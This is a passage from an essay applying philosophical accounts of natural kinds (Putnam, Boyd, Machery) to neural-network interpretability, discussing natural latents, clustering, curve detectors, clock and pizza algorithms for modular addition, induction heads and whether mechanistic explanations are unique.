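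The post also includes a small experiment with a well-known set of measurements from about 150 iris flowers. Wentworth and Lorell grouped the flowers twice with the same clustering algorithm, using different starting points. The group labels from each run had an entropy of about 1.57 bits. Knowing a flower's label in one run left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other, so the two sets of labels shared about 86 per cent of their information. This is encouraging, but both runs used the same algorithm and the same four measurements.

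Learners must also agree on how to divide the data into parts. Wentworth is willing to assume that different agents will agree about which things are near one another in space and time, and he hopes to build the other divisions from that. The choice of parts can determine whether a concept meets the redundancy condition. Suppose X₁ is what a person says and X₂ is what she believes. Whether she is lying depends on a mismatch between the two, so neither part alone reveals it, and lying fails the condition. If the parts are instead two long records of her conduct, each containing her statements and private notes, either might reveal a habit of lying.

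### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem could be true even if the world contained no interesting natural latents. The **natural abstraction hypothesis**, which Wentworth also defends, is the empirical claim that our world contains many of them, that they correspond to many of the concepts people use, and that very different learners will arrive at them. Unlike Lewis's natural properties, natural latents needn't have short definitions in physics, so they could include kinds such as dogs and chairs.

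Wentworth and Lorell cite measured similarities between networks and the way children learn words as evidence for widespread convergence. A child often needs only a few examples to learn what "dog" means. If her visual input were a million bits, there would be 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort possible inputs into dogs and everything else. No child could narrow these down from a few examples, so she must have a short list of candidate meanings before she hears the word.

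This argument shows that children start with a short list of possible meanings, but not where the list comes from. It might come from patterns in the world that any learner would find, or from human brains, which evolved to notice animals and objects of a certain size. Children have similar brains, so they would agree on what "dog" means in either case. Only the first explanation gives us reason to expect a neural network to have the same list.

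### Prediction without human concepts

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben questions whether networks need human concepts to perform complex tasks. A network trained to predict has to estimate conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a label given a photograph. This task doesn't require human concepts, and the network may learn human concepts, non-human ones or both. For example, a model might predict text about winter using one variable for cold surfaces that people slip on and another for liquids that burst pipes, with no variable for water.

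Linear identifiability doesn't resolve this objection. Under the theorem's conditions, if one model's last layer has no direction for water, the last layer of any other model with the same predictions has none either.

Natural latents provide a better reply. Suppose a network sees X₁ and uses a layer of activations to predict X₂ perfectly. That layer contains everything in X₁ that bears on X₂, so it satisfies mediation. By the theorem, it must determine any variable recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Estimating the right probabilities would therefore be enough to force the network to carry that information. For example, if a page about winter and the next page each reveal that they concern water, a network that perfectly predicts the second page from a summary of the first must include that fact in the summary.

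However, a language model predicts one token at a time, and a single token such as "the" rarely reveals what a text is about. The model can use the earlier text again before each token, so no single layer at any one position has to summarise everything. Even if a layer does determine whether a text concerns water, the information may be spread across several non-human variables, like the ones for slippery surfaces and burst pipes. Freiesleben's point therefore holds only in a weaker form, that good prediction can require a network to have the information behind a human concept, but not to store it as a separate feature.

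### Whether clusters are natural kinds

A similar dispute concerns clustering algorithms, which look for groups in unlabeled data. David Watson has argued that scientists can use these algorithms to discover natural kinds from data. Tom Sterkenburg has objected that there is no general guarantee that clustering will find them.

The difficulty is easy to see with four imaginary liquids:

| Liquid | Boiling point (°C) | Density (g/cm³) | Density (kg/m³) |
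| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 0.8 | 800 |
| B | 80 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| C | 100 | 0.8 | 800 |
| D | 100 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

An algorithm that groups nearby points will pair A with B and C with D if we enter densities in grams per cubic centimetre, because the boiling points differ by 20 and the densities by only 0.2. If we enter them in kilograms per cubic metre, the densities differ by 200, so it will instead pair A with C and B with D. Rescaling both properties to have the same spread makes the two groupings equally good. The liquids are the same in all three cases, so the grouping depends on how much weight someone decides to give each property. Putnam's "same liquid" relation also left open how much each property matters.

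A defender of clustering can reply that real kinds usually differ in many properties at once. Elms and beeches differ in their leaves, bark, seeds and DNA, so most choices of properties and units will separate them. In the terms of natural latents, researchers can recover the kind of tree from many different sets of measurements, whereas boiling point and density are unrelated in the four imaginary liquids. This is a good reason to trust clusters that persist when researchers change the measurements. But only further measurements can show that a cluster persists, and even one that does may come from how people collected the data. Photographs of lakes might fall into two clear groups because professionals took half of them and tourists took the rest.

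### Human instruments and human scales

Learners can only find patterns in what somebody has recorded. People shape that record through their instruments as well as their choice of what to photograph and write about. Ordinary cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and scientists build instruments to measure quantities that their theories treat as important. Most of these data also describe things much larger than molecules and much smaller than galaxies. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis conclude that models may agree because their data reflect a human point of view, and that learners with other instruments might learn different concepts.

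The mathematics of natural latents partly supports this objection, because a natural latent is defined relative to a particular set of data and a particular way of dividing it into parts. Even the temperature of a gas is a natural latent only if each part contains a great many molecules. The temperature can't be estimated well from the speed of one molecule, so redundancy would fail for a learner that treated single molecules as the parts.

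But choosing what to measure doesn't determine what the measurements will be. People chose to test the composition of lake water, but their choice didn't make samples from distant lakes give nearly the same result. An observer with quite different senses who made the same tests would find the same agreement. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that every learner will have our concepts than against the claim that our concepts track something real.

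Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents could also survive a change of theory or instruments. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and its central variable is a natural latent over them. Any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts, and fully explains how they are connected, must contain enough information to recover the old variable. They hope this might explain how Newton's concepts carry over into Einstein's theory of gravity. But Einstein's theory matches Newton's predictions only approximately, and only when gravity is weak and speeds are low, so the theorem in its present form doesn't cover this case.

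## Whether a feature found in many models is a natural kind

No theorem yet guarantees that a new model will share the concepts of earlier ones, so researchers have to generalise from the models they have already studied. Generalising is easier with natural kinds. A chemist who measures the boiling point of one sample of pure water can expect other samples to boil at the same temperature under the same conditions, because they share a structure. Researchers who work out how a curve detector operates in one vision model would like to generalise in the same way to curve detectors in other models.

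If something has to recur across models to count as a feature, nobody can discover that features recur. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers several definitions of "feature", and one of them has this problem because it counts a property of the input as a feature only if a large enough network will reliably devote a neuron to representing it. The paper's example is curve detectors. Putnam's account avoids the problem because people can name a kind from a few samples and find out later how far it extends.

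### "Curve detector" as a natural kind term

The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues described were particular neurons in a particular network. In Putnam's terms, those neurons are the samples, and responding to curves is the stereotype. The hidden structure would be the mechanism by which the network produces and uses the feature. A neuron in another network would then be a curve detector if it had the same mechanism as the normal samples, whether or not anyone knew what it was.

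Treating a mechanism as hidden structure extends both Putnam's account, which was about liquids, metals and animals, and the work of Olah and colleagues, who don't appeal to Putnam. Olah and colleagues come close to this view, because their test for universality requires matching weights as well as matching activity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* also comes close when it links natural kinds to universal mechanisms.

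Putnam's account of natural kinds may not extend to features in neural networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The account could still apply without one, because Oscar₁ had no definition of "same liquid" either. But chemists eventually found that composition explained most of what they wanted to know about liquids, and there may be no property that explains as much about networks.

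If the account of natural kind terms also applies to features, there can be false curve detectors, just as there can be false gold. A neuron might respond to every curve in a test set only because all the curves have a shadow on one side. It would fit the stereotype of a curve detector without having the mechanism. A real curve detector in a badly trained network might miss many curves and still be a curve detector, as an albino tiger is still a tiger without the usual colouring.

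Working out the mechanism of a curve detector is very slow, so researchers have tested claims about shared mechanisms on much simpler tasks. The most closely studied of these is modular addition.

### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to add numbers this way, wrapping around at 59. They found that networks that gave the right answers seemed to use different algorithms.

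Both main algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. If the numbers wrap around at 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 lies at 90 degrees. Their coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).

The **clock** algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. A network can do this by multiplying coordinates, since

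cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

which here is 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87, the cosine of 30 degrees.

The **pizza** algorithm averages the two points instead:

1. The average of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is about (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees.
2. Doubling that direction gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1.

The same answer can come from the opposite side of the circle. The average of 6 and 7 lies at 195 degrees, and doubling this gives 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30. All the pairs that add up to 1 have averages on one line through the centre, and the region around each line like this looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. The network can double the direction without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and simple neurons can compute absolute values. For 10 and 3, this approximation gives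 about 27 degrees, which is still closer to 1 than to any other number.

The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The average of 9 and 3 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 10 and 4, although the answers are 0 and 2. The scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer *c* show the difference:

clock score = cos(θ(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

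where θ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The pizza score has an extra factor that shrinks as the inputs get further apart on the circle.

| Sum, wrapping at 12 | Correct answer | Clock score for it | Pizza score for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A trained network gets around this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

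Zhong and colleagues compared these formulas with the outputs of a network whose attention layer was fixed so that it couldn't multiply the inputs. When they kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only its main circle and 91.4 per cent with three. With only the main circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, whereas the accuracy of a network with ordinary attention and a single circle didn't depend on the difference. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

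They then varied how much ordinary attention each network had. Networks with little attention mostly used the pizza algorithm, and networks with a lot mostly used the clock, with a fairly sharp change between the two. Some networks in between may combine both algorithms.

Many networks used neither in a recognisable form. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34 per cent of their successful one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones had circular arrangements. The rest placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless cites them, among others, when it describes the circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

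### Rearranging five objects

Modular addition is one of a large family of tasks in which a network combines two members of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether networks use one algorithm for the whole family. Their main example was the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the one that has the same effect as performing both.

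Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two rearrangements. They call this a representation, but that word already means something else here, so we will call it a matrix code. The simplest useful code assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. Combining two odd rearrangements gives an even one, just as −1 times −1 is 1. This code only narrows the answer to 60 candidates, but a code of 4 × 4 matrices can identify it uniquely.

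The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate *c* by adding up the diagonal of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm becomes the clock.

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for it in their main network. Two codes explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and deleting the other 15 per cent left the network's error unchanged. Deleting the directions that carried the product of the 4 × 4 matrices raised the error from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the roughly 4.8 expected from guessing.

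But the networks didn't all learn the same codes. Across 50 training runs that differed only in the random seed, most networks learned the code of 1s and −1s and the main 4 × 4 code, some learned others, and none learned the 6 × 6 code. The number of codes each network learned also varied. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the networks show weak universality, meaning that they follow common principles, but not strong universality, meaning that they all learn the same features and circuits. They still hope for a periodic table of features, from which each network would learn only some. A researcher could use such a table to list the features a network might learn, but not to predict which ones it would learn.

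### Is modular addition like jade?

If clock networks and pizza networks have different mechanisms, "modular adder" resembles "jade", a single name for two minerals. But the two might be one mechanism described in too much detail, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues. The paper compares them to a standard method for searching a network of links, which is still the same method when programmers write it with different data structures.

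Their algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to a set of evenly spaced candidates, called a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

A neuron can pick out a coset if its response rises and falls in a regular wave. If the numbers wrap around at 66 and the wave repeats 11 times, the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. If they wrap around at 67, six steps bring the wave almost back to its peak, so the neuron responds nearly equally to 0, 6 and 12. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset.

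If the right answer is 0, this wave gives 0 a score of 1 and 6 a score of 0.996, which hardly distinguishes them. A wave that repeats five times gives them scores of 1 and −0.95, so adding the two waves' scores gives totals of 2 for 0 and 0.05 for 6. Even a large problem needs only a few waves. McCracken and colleagues prove that when the numbers wrap around at 59, four randomly chosen waves have at least an even chance of separating the right answer from all the others by a modest margin. When the numbers wrap around at 5,900, eight waves are enough for the same chance.

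McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. They replaced the neurons' responses with fitted waves, and the networks still got every answer right in most settings. When the numbers wrapped around at 66, the networks tended to use waves that divide 66 evenly and so pick out exact cosets. This is the best evidence that something like the remainder theorem is involved, because we wouldn't expect that tendency in a network that merely happened to use waves.

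The claim that all these networks share an algorithm is weaker than it may sound. An approximate coset can include any number of steps, and McCracken and colleagues say that any wave-shaped neuron satisfies their theorem about cosets. Much of the evidence therefore shows that the neurons are wave-shaped, which Zhong and colleagues could accept.

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, many of the same researchers make a stronger claim about the geometry (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded two of the networks Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type, and looked at groups of neurons that share a wave, just before the neurons' nonlinear step. In both networks, the activations formed the disc that results from adding points on a circle, as the pizza algorithm does. The researchers conclude that the clock, although possible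 in theory, doesn't occur naturally.

The evidence in their appendix is less clear-cut. Zhong and colleagues had measured how similarly the output responds to the same small change in either input's coordinates. The similarity was 99 per cent in their main pizza network and 33 per cent in their main clock network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed this over every combination of inputs and outputs and still found a large average gap between the two types, although some individual networks overlapped. They also found that a few first-layer neurons in the clock networks already respond to the sum, because attention acts as a weak form of multiplication.

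The comparison with jade doesn't fit very well, because jadeite and nephrite are distinct minerals, whereas clock and pizza networks share their wave-shaped neurons and differ by degrees in how they combine them. Whether the difference matters depends on what someone wants to know, as it does for Putnam's "same liquid". McCracken and colleagues' description is enough to know what sort of neurons to expect in a new network, but not to predict which sums the network will get wrong after losing most of its circles.

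### Induction heads

The name of one well-known component of language models, the **induction head**, clearly refers to a behaviour. An attention head is a part of a transformer that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an induction head is one that continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Oscar Wren" and the model has just read "Oscar" again, the head attends to "Wren" and makes it more likely as the next token. Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied these heads in many models in 2022. They identified them by giving the models repeated sequences of random tokens and checking which heads attended to the token that came next the previous time and copied it.

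Interpretability researchers at Anthropic have described two ways to build one, both of which need help from a head in an earlier layer:

- **By label.** The earlier head marks every token with the identity of the token before it. "Wren" then carries the mark "after Oscar", and the induction head attends to tokens with that mark.
- **By position.** The earlier head finds the previous "Oscar" and copies its position in the text, say 57. The induction head then attends to position 58.

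If "induction head" means any head with this behaviour, both count, and the term has a plain definition, like "hunter" and unlike "water". If the term instead refers to whatever has the mechanism of the heads that researchers first studied, a head built the other way behaves like an induction head but isn't one. Researchers can use the term in either sense, but they should be clear which they mean, because the behavioural definition supports fewer predictions. If we know only that a new model has an induction head in the behavioural sense, we can predict how the model will continue a repeated sequence, but not whether the earlier head works with labels or positions, or what will happen if we interfere with it.

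### Experiments that Archimedes would accept

Putnam's argument about Archimedes and the false gold suggests a procedure for two features that seem to be the same:

1. Describe how each feature might work, including what feeds into it and what it affects.
2. Look for an input or an intervention on which those descriptions predict different results.
3. Run the same test on both models.
4. If the results differ, decide whether the difference matters for the conclusion that one wants to carry from one model to the other.

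To distinguish the two kinds of induction head, a researcher could change the position that the earlier head passes on, replacing 57 with 67. A head built by position should then attend to position 68, while a head built by label should still attend to "Wren". Some ordinary texts might also distinguish them. If "Oscar" has already appeared twice with different surnames, a head built by label can attend to both surnames, but a head built by position might receive a blend of the two positions and attend to neither surname.

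Modular addition shows why step 2 includes interventions. When numbers wrap around at 59, there are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, and successful clock and pizza networks both get all of them right. Unlike the fur and dog features, they can't be told apart by testing rare inputs. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by removing circles from both networks.

A difference that appears only after removing circles may not matter in ordinary use, because the removal puts a network into states it would never reach by itself. Two networks that break in different ways may be equally reliable when nobody interferes. But the difference does help predict what would happen if further training or compression damaged the networks in a similar way.

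The procedure can refute a claim that two features are the same, but it can't prove one, because there is always another test that nobody has thought of. In the same way, Archimedes' tests couldn't prove that a piece of real gold was gold.

### When several mechanisms fit one network

So far, the comparison with water has assumed that each network has one mechanism to find. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends this assumption. It holds that a network contains exactly one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, in terms of the computations it performs on what it has learned to represent. A researcher's explanation that gives the same outputs as the network is faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer.

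Experiments on small networks cast doubt on whether a feature found in many models is a natural kind. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for tiny networks that compute logical functions such as XOR. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the usual causal tests for the same network.

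A mild version of the problem arises in network B, the XOR network that computes r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1). We can describe its first neuron as counting the 1s in the input and its second as correcting the count when there are two. We can also describe the first as detecting "at least one" and the second as detecting "both", so that the network answers yes for "at least one but not both". If we copy either neuron's value from a run on one of the four inputs into a run on another, and count any output above ½ as a yes, both descriptions correctly predict the network's answer every time.

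These descriptions are compatible, since a count of 1 or 2 is a way of detecting "at least one". A finer test supports the counting description. If we copy the first neuron's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the output becomes 2 instead of 1, which only the counting description predicts. Chemists can likewise describe water in more or less detail without disagreeing about what it is.

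Incompatible descriptions are a bigger problem, and Chughtai and colleagues' rearrangement networks may be an example. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on the same task under the same conditions, and concluded that the networks work with cosets instead of multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues take this to refute the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. Yet Chughtai and colleagues had supported that claim with a usually persuasive kind of evidence, deleting parts of a network and observing the effects. If both descriptions fit a sample network but classify some new network differently, there is no definite answer to whether the new network has the same mechanism as the sample. This resembles the qua problem about the echidna.

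Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a more sweeping result, also in 2025. A common test of whether a network implements an algorithm is to translate the algorithm's variables into the network's activations, change both in corresponding ways, and check that they still agree. They showed that if the translation can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network passes this test for every algorithm. In one experiment, an algorithm for a simple language task perfectly matched a language model with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

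Researchers usually allow only simple translations, such as linear ones, so the choice of mechanism isn't arbitrary. But the verdict then depends partly on that restriction, just as a stitching result depends on the joining layer. This dependence also weakens the claim that a network's explanation is unique. The activations at each layer are unique, but researchers still have to say which algorithmic steps they correspond to, and several answers may be acceptable.

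### Kinds without an essence

If the hidden structure isn't unique, features might still form natural kinds in a looser sense. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many kinds, especially in biology, are **homeostatic property clusters**. Members of a cluster tend to share a set of properties because some causal mechanism keeps those properties together, but no single property is essential. Tigers tend to have stripes, walk on four legs and eat meat because of their shared ancestry and development, but an animal can lack any one of these traits and still be a tiger.

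Curve detectors fit this description fairly well. They tend to respond to curves at one angle, appear alongside neurons for other angles, receive input from line detectors, and feed into detectors for more complex shapes. These properties presumably occur together because people train vision models on photographs full of edges and outlines. On Boyd's view, a finding about curve detectors in one model should therefore carry over to models trained under similar pressures. It may not carry over to a model trained on X-rays, even if a few of that model's neurons respond to curves. Zhong and colleagues' results illustrate this, since the amount of attention in a network largely determined whether it had the cluster of properties typical of a pizza network.

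Matthew Slater's account requires only that the cluster of properties be **stable**, not that a mechanism hold it together. A cluster is stable if finding some of the properties makes the others reliably likely across the relevant range of circumstances. This suits researchers who can count features in many models but can't explain why training produces them. If 95 of 100 vision models with one curve-tuned neuron also had neurons for the full set of angles, a researcher could reasonably expect the full set in the next model of the same sort. But without knowing why the properties go together, she would have little idea which changes to the design or the data would separate them, so she would be guessing if she generalised beyond the range she had sampled.

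Häggqvist and Wikforss deny that cluster theories can rescue Putnam's account of what words refer to. They may be right, and the issue matters for whether "curve detector" has had a fixed extension since someone introduced the term. It matters less for whether a finding will generalise, because a cluster can support good predictions even if its boundary is vague.

Ingo Brigandt thinks we should judge a proposed kind by how well it serves the purpose for which scientists group things together, and that different purposes can call for different groupings. This fits the dispute over modular addition, where both sides agree on much of the data. It also means that a researcher who reports that a feature "generalises" has to say what she wants to do with it. Two models' deception features might be similar enough for a study of how models understand fiction, but too different for a monitor built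 on one model to work on the other.

People choose the aim, but whether a grouping serves it depends on the models, so kinds are not a matter of taste. If a monitor fails on the second model, changing the vocabulary won't make it work.

### Whether concepts form one kind

The discussion so far concerns features, but a model's concept of water may involve many of them. The philosopher Edouard Machery has argued that even in human psychology, the word "concept" doesn't refer to a natural kind, and that psychologists should stop using it. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, reconstructs the argument and rejects it.

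Machery thinks that psychologists use "concept" for the knowledge about a thing that people retrieve by default, immediately and in every context, when they classify it or reason about it. He finds at least three sorts of such knowledge:

- A **prototype** records typical properties. For water, these might include being clear and tasteless.
- **Exemplars** are memories of particular cases, such as the river near one's home.
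- A **theory** contains causal and general knowledge, such as the fact that water expands when it freezes.

People use their knowledge of water in different ways. Someone might judge that a rust-red liquid is unlike typical water but still recognise it at once as water because it closely resembles a spring she remembers. She doesn't need either comparison to work out why her pipes burst in January.

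Machery adapts a test from Boyd. A class is a natural kind if its members tend to share many scientifically relevant properties because of some causal mechanism, and it is the largest class of which this is true. He thinks the relevant properties are what sort of information is stored and how people compute with it. Prototypes, exemplars and theories differ in both, so he counts them as three kinds.

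Requiring the class to be the largest also helps with modular addition. If the relevant properties are wave-shaped neurons and a small number of waves, then clock networks alone aren't a kind, because pizza networks share those properties. There may be two kinds if the relevant properties include how a network fails when it loses its circles. The test doesn't determine which properties are relevant, so it makes the disagreement more precise but doesn't settle it.

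Neither Machery's argument nor Löhr's reply is about neural networks, but if Machery is right about people, the same may be true of models. Two models could then share a prototype of water but differ in their theories of it. A researcher who finds a direction by averaging over typical sentences about water has probably found something like a prototype. Even if that direction transfers perfectly to a second model, the two models may reason differently about frozen pipes. Similarly, two models might share a prototype of deception that covers the liars of ordinary fiction, while only one of them has a theory of how a true statement can mislead.

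Löhr objects that concepts needn't be limited to what people retrieve by default, and that Machery sorts concepts by the wrong property. He thinks psychologists should look at functional integration, meaning how pieces of information are connected in memory. These connections determine when and how people retrieve the information. He argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories don't differ in functional integration, and that some bodies of information are integrated enough to count as a natural kind.

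A researcher can test for integration between the parts of a concept more directly in a model than in a person. She could suppress the features that represent water's typical appearance and check whether the model still explains burst pipes correctly. If its explanations get worse, and suppressing unrelated features of similar strength doesn't have the same effect, the parts probably work together. A match with a second model in one part is then some evidence that the other parts match too. If the explanations don't change, she would have to compare each part with its counterpart in the second model separately.
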